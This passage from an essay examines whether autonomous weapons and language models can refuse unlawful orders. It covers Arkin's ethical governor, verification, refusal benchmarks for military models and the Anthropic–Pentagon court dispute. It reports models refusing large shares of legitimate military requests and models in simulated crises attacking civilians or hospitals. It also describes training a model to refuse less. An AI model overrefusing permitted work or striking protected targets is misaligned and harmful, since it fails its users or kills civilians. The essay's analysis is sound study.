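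The word "believes" limits what this proves. If a drone's map omits a clinic, the drone believes that bombing the building violates nothing, so v(p) is 0 and the property holds even though the attack kills patients. The property also holds if the planner mislabels the plan. Dennis and colleagues had good reason to write properties this way, because a designer can examine every decision a program might make but not everything that might happen in the world. The proof rules out one cause of wrongful attacks, which is software choosing an attack that it believes is wrong.

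The property also doesn't guarantee a refusal. If the planner offers only three ways to attack, Ethan will choose the least bad one. It can refuse only if "hold fire" is on the list, and the policy has to rate how serious holding fire is. A designer who ranked the loss of a friendly patrol as worse than the deaths of two civilians would get a machine that killed the civilians, and the model checker would confirm that it had followed its policy. To make refusal certain, the designer would have to rank unlawful attacks as worse than everything else, including holding fire.

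Someone also has to translate the rules into a formal version before anyone can prove that a machine follows them. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes an attempt to prove that an unmanned aircraft's control system obeyed the Rules of the Air. The British regulations run to about 15,000 words, some passages have more than one reasonable reading, and formalising all of them was impractical. The proof is meaningful only if the formal version means the same as the original and the model behaves like the real aircraft. The laws of war would be even harder to formalise because, unlike the Rules of the Air, they require someone to judge how many deaths are excessive.

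Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that this kind of verification assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen. This is a fair warning about battlefield use. He also objects that it assumes only one possible plan, but that objection is harder to accept because Ethan's purpose is to compare several plans.

### Logical guns and a minimal weapon

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, wants machines to prove from explicit principles that an action is permissible before they take it. Dennis and Fisher write that Arkin's group is generally credited with the first working system, but Nallur traces rule-based governors back to a 2006 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues. Bringsjord and two colleagues later simulated an AI that locks a would-be mass shooter's gun. That AI refuses an individual rather than an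 army, and it has to judge the person holding the gun as well as the people in front of it.

According to Nallur, Bringsjord's group found that their logical governor was slow and that even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee its behaviour. Faster computers help with the speed but not with the contradictions, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. If one rule implies that a strike is permitted and another implies that it isn't, a program that applies this logic literally could prove that bombing a school is permitted. Arkin's governor avoids conflict between its two kinds of rule, prohibitions and obligations, by always putting prohibitions first.

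Two Australian researchers, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, propose a much narrower machine called "minimally-just" AI. It would only refuse to attack protected targets, such as marked hospitals and people who are surrendering. People would remain responsible for all other legal judgements, including whether an attack was necessary or proportionate. A missile with this software might recognise a red cross on a roof and turn away, even though its operator had selected the building.

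This is easier to build and test than a full governor. Engineers could show the software 10,000 pictures of marked hospitals and count how many it missed. It would also rarely refuse, so commanders might tolerate it. But if the software recognises nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas Arkin's governor blocks an attack unless an obligation requires it. An unmarked clinic or a family in a taxi would get no protection. An enemy could also illegally paint red crosses on ammunition stores, and the missile might turn away.

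The designs differ in what they check and in how far their developers have taken them:

| Design | What it checks | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | Prohibitions, obligations and expected harm | Before each shot | Prototype for a simulated drone |
| Naval Postgraduate School | The structure of mission orders, then the constraints on each task | Before launch and during the mission | Software for simulated naval missions |
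| Consequence engine | Predicted harm to people and to the robot | Before each action | Small robots in a laboratory |
| Ethan | Violations in each proposed plan | When normal procedures no longer work | Verified program for unmanned aircraft scenarios |
| Bringsjord's locked gun | Whether the user may fire | Before the shot | Simulation |
| Minimally-just AI | Signs that a target is protected | Before the weapon strikes | Proposal for a narrow veto |

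A weapon could combine several of these systems. The Naval Postgraduate School's software could check the orders before launch, a governor could check each shot, and a minimal veto could keep looking for a red cross while the missile is in the air.

### Moral questions that no program can settle

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that no machine can always act morally, even if it has all the facts and one choice is clearly right. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

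The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program A could always determine whether another program stops. A programmer could then write a program A′ that takes any program B and uses A to check whether B stops when it receives its own code as input. A′ runs forever if A outputs yes and stops if A outputs no. When A′ receives its own code, it therefore runs forever if A outputs that it stops, and stops if A outputs that it doesn't. A is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

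Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral problem by imagining an engineer with a criminal past who delivers software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot guard must detain her if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and let her go otherwise. But she could hide the dangerous command behind another computation, so that it runs only if that computation stops. The robot would have to solve the halting problem to know whether she was guilty.

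It doesn't help if she promises that the software always finishes quickly. For an input n characters long, the software could run the hidden computation for just n steps and send the train onto the closed track if the computation has stopped by then. Every run would be short, but a dangerous input exists only if the hidden computation eventually stops, so the robot still faces the same problem.

In the military version of Englert and colleagues' scenario, terrorists have tampered with the software of driverless vehicles, and convoys are causing fatal crashes. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their code. A drone must use deadly force if, and only if, the code is malicious. Englert and colleagues conclude that any such drone must fail in some cases, although they accept that these cases may be rare and artificial.

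The halting problem rules out a program that always reaches the right answer, but it allows one that sometimes stops without an answer. A weapon could therefore run its check for a limited time, attack only if it has established that the attack is permissible, and refuse otherwise.

This reply works well for the convoy. A drone could try one input after another on the vehicle's software and fire only after finding one that causes a crash. Given unlimited time, it will find a dangerous input if one exists. If none exists, it can never prove this, but it can hold its fire without proof. However, a malicious convoy may kill people while the drone is still searching. The reply works less well for the railway engineer, because both defaults can do harm. If the robot detains her whenever it is unsure, an innocent woman may stay locked up forever, and if it releases her, workers may die.

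The argument also has little bearing on the governor's own rules. Arkin's prototype compares a finite list of rules with a finite list of facts, so it always finishes. The difficulty arises when a machine has to judge any program that anyone might write, and designers can avoid much of it by writing software that is simple enough to check. Englert and colleagues recommend something similar. They want manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a proof, which a computer can check, that the software meets the specification. (They would still prefer that nobody developed lethal autonomous weapons at all.)

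They also worry that a government could excuse a war crime by calling it a mathematically unavoidable error. That excuse would be weak if the weapon could have held its fire, because an undecidable question does not force a weapon to attack.

### Proposals and military programmes since 2024

Some recent designs default to caution. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a mission system that uses language models. The system's rules for guarding a checkpoint require defensive monitoring whenever someone's intentions are ambiguous, and no operator may override the rules of engagement. The monitoring requirement reduces false permissions only if the software recognises that a situation is ambiguous.

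*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something close to the Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders. A commander's approval would turn the mission plan into a cryptographically signed legal document, and software would apply its clauses before the system acted. In drones and other physical systems, the hardware would enforce the clauses too, which should make them harder to remove than if they were only in software. If the system lost contact, its authority to act would end at limits set in the plan. The paper's example is a fictional exercise with a search-and-rescue drone, so it doesn't show how the idea would work with a weapon.

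The largest recent American effort aims to measure machines, not to make them refuse orders. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, a name that alludes to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. The researchers are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The call for proposals asked for these benchmarks and a prototype system for running them, not for a governor. *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) reports that one contract went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. According to Saab, a defence manufacturer, another went to a team that it leads with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

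Such benchmarks would be useful, because the designers of refusing machines have mostly set their own tests. Nallur found that researchers often count an ethical machine as a success if it resolves a chosen dilemma the way they wanted. A common test could put an Arkin-style governor and a minimal veto through the same thousand strikes. It should report false refusals and false permissions separately, because a machine that blocks 50 lawful strikes would get the same 95% accuracy as one that permits 50 attacks on civilians.

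DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes training software that West Point, the US Army's academy, is testing in a philosophy course. Cadets decide how to use autonomous weapons in a simulated situation, and the software gives their decisions an ethical score. It cannot refuse orders, but it may help future commanders give fewer unethical ones.

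## Can a language model do the refusing, and who decides what it refuses?

Arkin's governor can only compare fixed rules with facts that other software has put into a standard form. A language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, can read an order in plain English together with a treaty and an intelligence report. Many of these models already refuse some requests. They are therefore obvious candidates for the governor's job, but their refusals work very differently from the governor's.

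### A tendency instead of a rule

Developers usually teach refusal late in training, by showing the model examples of requests it should decline or rewarding it for declining them. This adjusts the numbers inside the network until the model is likely to refuse similar requests. Investigators can read the governor's ban on attacking hospitals in its memory, but a language model contains no such line, so they have to ask it many times and in many ways to find out whether it would help plan such an attack. Commanders cannot edit a trained tendency the way they can redraw a kill zone. They can write rules of engagement into the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them every time.

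A language model responds to the wording of a request as well as to the facts. If a soldier who clears roads asks how insurgents hide bombs, the model may refuse because a terrorist might ask something similar. Suppose an officer asks it to assign two missiles to grid square 4417, where there is a clinic. Nothing in his request sounds alarming, so the model may comply, even if it has a map that shows the clinic.

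### How often do models refuse legitimate requests?

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models and three military ones. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops military models. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic and common requests that a model might consider unsafe. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacked the knowledge. Some of the results were:

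| Model | Answered | Deflected | No output | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 0% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 0% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 98.2% |

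Soldiers would meet far fewer refusals in everyday work, because the veterans chose to write requests that models were likely to refuse. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much. But its own 20B model refused no less often than most of the others. The company had built it by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military tasks. The OpenAI model refused 97.0% of the requests, so the military training had barely reduced refusals.

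*ARMOR 2025* (2026) reports much lower refusal rates on different questions, such as when the rules of engagement authorise an attack and how to treat detainees. DeepSeek R1 refused only 1.3% of these and Claude 4.5 Haiku 1.1%, but the refusals tended to fall on high-consequence questions, where a soldier most needs an answer. A refusal rate therefore means little without knowing who chose the questions and why.

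A model's tendency to refuse can also change in ways that are hard to predict. Grok 4.1 Fast comes in two versions, one of which reasons in writing before it answers. FitzGerald and colleagues found that the reasoning version refused 83.3% of the veterans' requests, while the other refused 41.6%. On a second set of 1,047 requests, written by a language model, the reasoning version refused less often than the other (75.2% versus 84.3%).

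### How often do they miss unlawful ones?

Language models refuse most openly unlawful requests. Hernandez Delgado describes a 2025 experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help to break the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at giving legal explanations, which accompanied 80% of its refusals.

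GPT-4o nevertheless attacked civilian objects when it had to choose targets itself. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as military decision-makers over several turns. All three violated the principle of distinction, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that a prompt asking for help to kill civilians explicitly describes the crime, while a model planning a campaign has to detect that one of its targets is civilian. A governor also has to detect violations that nobody has pointed out, so the simulations are the more relevant test.

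*WARBENCH* (2026) measured how well models complied with the laws of war in 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a portable device, scored 31.0%. Small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. These failures matter because a drone that may lose its radio link cannot depend on a large model in a distant data centre. The most advanced models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several objectives.

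In the same benchmark, how readily a model refused did not predict whether it would comply with the law when it took part. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence and humanitarian dilemmas were the same as in other regions. By contrast, the ban on attacking hospitals in Arkin's governor applies regardless of country.

Newer versions of these models already exist and may well make fewer errors. However, a higher score on legal questions would not by itself show that a newer model no longer misses unlawful targets that nobody has pointed out.

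Developers have also made military models that refuse less. FitzGerald and colleagues raised EdgeRunner 20B's answer rate on the veterans' requests from 3.0% to 69.5%, with an average loss of 2% on other military tasks. They argue that military models should reach zero refusals, though they would keep safety behaviours that do not interfere with a mission. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), which describes the original model, adds that the company's models must follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement. But the refusal benchmark contains only requests that EdgeRunner considers legitimate, so a model that would help with anything, including a massacre, would get a perfect score. The benchmark should therefore be paired with a test of whether the model still refuses unlawful orders.

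### A language model as a checker

A weapon could use a language model to check another system's proposals, as the governor checks the robot's controller. FitzGerald and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, using one model to judge the others' replies. Without a search for phrases such as "I can't", the judge marked many full answers as refusals or deflections, typically because the violent content triggered its own safety training and it then misapplied its instructions. A model that checked attacks would regularly process violent content, so it could easily make the same mistake.

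The researchers also compared three judges, which agreed with each other 98.6% to 99.4% of the time. Models with similar training can make the same mistakes, so high agreement doesn't prove that the judges are accurate. The researchers say they would still like to measure the judges' accuracy directly against replies labeled by people.

It would be safer to add a language model to a rule-based governor than to replace the governor with it. The weapon could fire only if both permitted the attack, and a blank or vague reply from the model would count as a refusal. Suppose the governor misses 10% of unlawful attacks and the model misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both will miss only

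0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

However, false refusals would add up. If the governor wrongly blocks 5% of lawful attacks and the model wrongly blocks 10%, together they block

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

These numbers are invented, and independence is a generous assumption, since both systems may rely on the same faulty map.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a dispute about the military use of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, reached the American courts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces many of the parties' emails and statements. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department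 to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

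An incident during a military operation added to the distrust. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned Claude's use in the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The court record does not show what the executive's concern was. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

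On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

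On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

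OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor's contract, so his memo is weak evidence of how well that layer works.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so and noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

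The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law at issue, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to disrupt its function, and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work, but the ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that she thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly.

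Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court to reject the request. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

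### Did the company refuse, or did the model?

This was mainly a refusal by a company, through the terms of a contract. Anthropic has three ways of limiting what people do with Claude, and they differ between the commercial model and Claude Gov, the version for national-security users:

| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions | Tailored to national-security users |
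| Monitoring during use | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | More restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the last of these, as it applied to the department, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter a model after delivery or shut it down. If officers had put Claude in an autonomous weapon, they would have broken the agreement, but the exclusions, unlike an ethical governor, could not have stopped the weapon from firing.

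The model's own refusals were a secondary issue. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that Claude declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to solve the problem. PJ Media, a conservative outlet, reports that the record in the appeals case describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Those requests involved reading and analysis rather than firing a weapon.

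The D.C. Circuit nevertheless gave the model's behaviour considerable weight. According to the Associated Press, the majority noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. RedState reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, concluded that training a model to refuse deliberately manipulates how it functions, which made manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". "Black box" is a fair description of a trained tendency to refuse, but it applies to other language models too. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

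This reasoning could apply well beyond language models. A drone sold with a built-in ban on bombing hospitals would also be designed not to perform certain tasks. The department might well want such a ban, and it would still have to decide that the ban posed a national-security risk before excluding the manufacturer. But if the ruling stands, the manufacturer's good intentions would not protect it from exclusion. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports a similar complaint from Anthropic, which argues in its petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor.

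### Who should set the limits?

The department argues that a vendor should not constrain operations that the law allows, because officers and elected leaders, not company executives, answer for military decisions. Michael stated in a court declaration that, according to Anthropic's leaders, the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Suppose a hundred drones are approaching a ship, and only software can aim the ship's guns fast enough. If the captain must first ask a supplier whether this counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", he may lose the ship before anyone answers. A force that buys from ten suppliers might also have to keep track of ten different sets of limits in one battle.

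This is a good argument against needing a company's permission during an operation. Amodei accepted much of it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him saying the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The argument also supports buying a different model, but not punishing the company that declined to sell on the department's terms.

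One weakness of the "any lawful use" standard is that the government's lawyers usually decide what is lawful before a court can. The Bush administration's narrow definition of torture, described earlier, shows how far their interpretations can go. In principle, a model that refused only unlawful orders would meet the standard. In practice, a model that reliably refuses to help kill prisoners will sometimes refuse lawful requests too. If the department treats every such mistake as a defect, developers will be under pressure to reduce all refusals, including the correct ones.

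Developers have the best claim to set limits that depend on how well their models work, because they have seen the test results. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A crane manufacturer may similarly refuse to let a customer exceed the crane's rated load, even if no law forbids it. This argument supports Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons more than its position on surveillance, since a model could be excellent at surveillance and still threaten Americans' privacy. One developer's refusal also achieves little if another signs a contract the same day. And a developer can remove its own limits when money is short, without asking anyone who would be affected.

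A legislature can bind all suppliers and the armed force at once, so no company loses business by accepting a limit. Voters can remove its members, so it is the natural body to decide how far a government may watch its own citizens, particularly if Amodei is right that existing law did not anticipate AI. But legislatures are slow and have difficulty supervising secret uses. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports would help legislators understand what goes wrong, but would not determine which orders a model should refuse.

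A treaty could bind the enemy too, which addresses the fear that restraint by one side will only help the other. States already accept a treaty ban on attacking hospitals, so a developer that trains a model to respect it is not imposing its own morality on its customer. New limits on autonomous weapons would need a new agreement, and it is harder to inspect another state's software than to count its missiles. A treaty is also unlikely to specify how many lawful strikes a model may wrongly block for each unlawful one it stops. An armed force would still have to choose that number, preferably using the developer's test results, with an outside body able to check them.

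## Can the machine know enough to refuse correctly?

A governor can block an attack on a clinic only if its data show that the building is a clinic. Arkin's group assumed that "accurate target discrimination with associated uncertainty measures" would be possible in the confusion of battle. This requires sensors that usually identify targets correctly and software that estimates how likely each identification is to be wrong. The group tested neither, because the simulator gave its drone the correct identifications. Dennis and Fisher found that other ethical machines also relied on very simple evidence or received the facts in a convenient form, and they call gathering varied evidence a particularly under-explored part of the field.

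### What a certainty score is worth

A certainty score is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right. A calibrated program correctly labels nine in ten of the targets it scores at 0.90. With such scores, a commander who raises the threshold reduces the share of mistaken attacks. If the scores are badly calibrated, he can't tell how often the program will be wrong at the threshold he chooses.

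In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that recognised missiles. Its training data showed a single missile at an oblique angle. When it was shown several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, although it was 90% confident. A governor with a threshold of 0.85, or even 0.89, would have accepted those identifications, even if every prohibition in its memory had been correct.

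Calibration can also fail when the images look just like the training data. Suppose a program correctly labels 95% of fighters and mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters. If half the people at a camp are fighters, 98% of those it labels as fighters really are:

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 98%

In a market where one person in a hundred is a fighter, the same program with the same error rates is usually wrong:

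(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 32%

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A drone that flies from the camp to the market needs new scores, and to calculate them somebody has to estimate how many fighters are in the market.

People in disguise are even harder for a machine to detect. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, recounts an exercise in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to approach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A targeting system that fails to detect someone usually misses an enemy, but a governor may miss a civilian, so its estimate of collateral damage could leave out a family sheltering under a tarpaulin. Newer image software may well be better at detecting people from strange angles and in strange postures,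 but that has to be tested with people who are trying to fool it.

Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that a drone over Afghanistan would have had to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from many angles and in changing light, while both the drone and the people were moving. It would also have had to count unarmed people, including children, to estimate the harm from an attack. Even perfect recognition of rifles would not be enough, because in some war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Similarly, a tank may be decommissioned and standing in a playground, and a warship may belong to a neutral state and be passing through.

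Sparrow nevertheless accepts that the problem is much smaller in narrowly restricted settings. An armed drone that only hunts submarines in a closed stretch of ocean has far fewer ways to confuse a civilian with a fighter. He thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents or against infantry in cities for the foreseeable future, but that the difficulty of identifying targets does not rule them out everywhere. He supports a ban for a different reason, that such weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity.

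### Why most refusals could be wrong

Even a governor with low error rates could issue mostly mistaken refusals. Suppose it checks 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. It refuses 9 of the unlawful orders, but also 5% of the 990 lawful ones. With these invented numbers, it issues

9 + (0.05 × 990) = 58.5 refusals

and the share that are correct is

9 / 58.5 ≈ 15%

As with the detector of vengeful orders, the cause is that lawful orders outnumber unlawful ones by 99 to 1. The governor's permissions are much more reliable. Only about one in 940 is wrong, although a wrong permission may allow a massacre.

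Changing the threshold trades one error for the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows are equally invented:

| Setting | Unlawful orders permitted | Lawful orders refused | Total refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 of 10 | 1% (about 10) | About 16 | 38% |
| Middle | 1 of 10 | 5% (about 50) | About 59 | 15% |
| Strict | 0 of 10 | 20% (198) | 208 | 5% |

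Moving from the middle to the strict setting blocks one more unlawful attack, but also about 150 more lawful ones. That is worthwhile only if carrying out an unlawful attack is at least about 150 times as bad as refusing a lawful one. Whether it is that much worse depends largely on how long the lawful attacks can wait.

An operator who has seen fifty mistaken refusals will probably expect the next one to be mistaken too. He will usually be right, so the habit will be hard to break. If he requests an override every time and his superior always agrees, all ten unlawful attacks go ahead. Hundreds of correct permissions also encourage automation bias, which makes him less likely to notice the one unlawful attack that the governor allowed.

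A second check of the refused orders could remove most of the mistaken refusals. Suppose a different sensor, with the same error rates as the first check, examines each refused order. It would confirm about 8.1 of the 9 correct refusals but only about 2.5 of the 49.5 mistaken ones. The operator would then see 10 or 11 refusals instead of 59, about 77% of them correct. However, roughly one more unlawful attack per thousand orders would go ahead. This works only if the two checks make independent mistakes. A second check made through the same fog, or against the same old map, would mostly repeat the first error.

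The share of refusals that are correct also depends on how often the army gives unlawful orders. If 200 of the 1,000 orders were unlawful, the governor would issue 180 correct refusals and 40 mistaken ones, so about 82% would be correct. Its refusals would therefore be most reliable in armies that often give unlawful orders, but those armies are also the least likely to install it.

### Can a table judge proportionality?

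Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it causes as little civilian harm as possible. The hard problem is to decide whether the military advantage justifies the remaining harm, and he argues that this takes human judgement. The governor tries to solve the easy problem by searching for a release position. For the hard problem, it only consults its proportionality table, which people fill in before the mission.

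Sparrow's account of proportionality shows how much such a table omits. The number of civilian deaths that an attack may knowingly cause depends on:

- the advantage that destroying the target would bring
- the other ways of attacking it
- the consequences of leaving it alone for now, including whether another opportunity is likely
- the other ways of achieving the same objective
- the weapons available

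Arkin's prototype has a score for the target's importance and a list of the drone's own weapons. It has no information about whether the convoy will be alone on an open road in twenty minutes, or whether engineers could stop it by destroying a bridge. A commander who considered those alternatives might conclude that even one civilian death would be excessive.

The usual reply is that commanders already reduce civilian deaths to numbers. Modern air forces use software to estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people it will kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for air strikes they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. It would be inconsistent to accept such calculations from a headquarters and call them meaningless in a drone.

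This reply defends the damage estimator well, but the table less well. The limit of 30 deaths only determined who had to make the decision. An estimate of 31 sent it to a more senior person, but an estimate of 29 did not make the strike lawful. A governor could use its limits in the same way, by referring doubtful attacks to a human and approving an attack itself only when it expects almost no harm to civilians.

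One advantage of a table over a commander's judgement is that people can write it calmly, and lawyers can review it, before anyone is under pressure. For a missile launcher in an empty desert, where the circumstances hardly vary, a fixed limit may be good enough. But in a city, the people writing the table often fail to anticipate the facts that matter most.

### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

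Arkin's algorithm has a branch for fighters who have surrendered or are wounded, but it runs only after the software has recognised the surrender or the wound. A man lying still on the ground may be wounded, dead, asleep or aiming a rifle.

Surrender at least involves a signal, because the law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at an American reconnaissance drone, and its operators understood that they were surrendering. Software could learn to recognise white flags and raised hands, and states could agree on a signal that machines detect reliably. But a conscript may never have heard of that signal, so the software would still have to recognise improvised ones.

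Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that high-altitude bombing gives nobody a chance to surrender either, and the law does not ban it for that reason. This answers the objection for weapons that strike within seconds, but it is less convincing for a drone that circles for an hour with a camera good enough to see someone waving a white cloth.

Arkin's argument about self-preservation is strongest for wounded fighters. A soldier may shoot a wounded man for fear that he is hiding a grenade. A robot can wait for the man to move, and if he does have a grenade, the army may lose a machine instead of a person. But if the man is threatening other soldiers, the robot's delay puts them in danger.

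Civilians who join the fighting are harder still to classify. They lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian takes a direct part if his act is likely to cause sufficient harm, causes it directly and is meant to support one side against the other. A driver who delivers ammunition to guns at the front meets this test, but one who drives the same crates from a factory to a port does not. The truck looks the same on camera in both cases, so the weapon needs information about the truck's destination and purpose.

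Human soldiers cannot see a driver's purpose either, and they often guess wrong. But they can stop the truck, question the driver or ask someone who knows the road. A governor could avoid much of the difficulty by permitting attacks only on people who are firing at that moment. That rule would be stricter than the law and would cause many false refusals, which may be acceptable on a patrol. It would still produce some false permissions, because the person firing may be a shopkeeper shooting at looters, with no part in the war.

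### Is an "ethical governor" a coherent idea?

Some critics think the design would be flawed even with perfect sensors. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calls the comparison with Watt's steam governor dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a steady speed, so the governor serves his interests. A military that builds an ethical governor wants to win, and the governor gets in its way. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in Arkin's proposed design.

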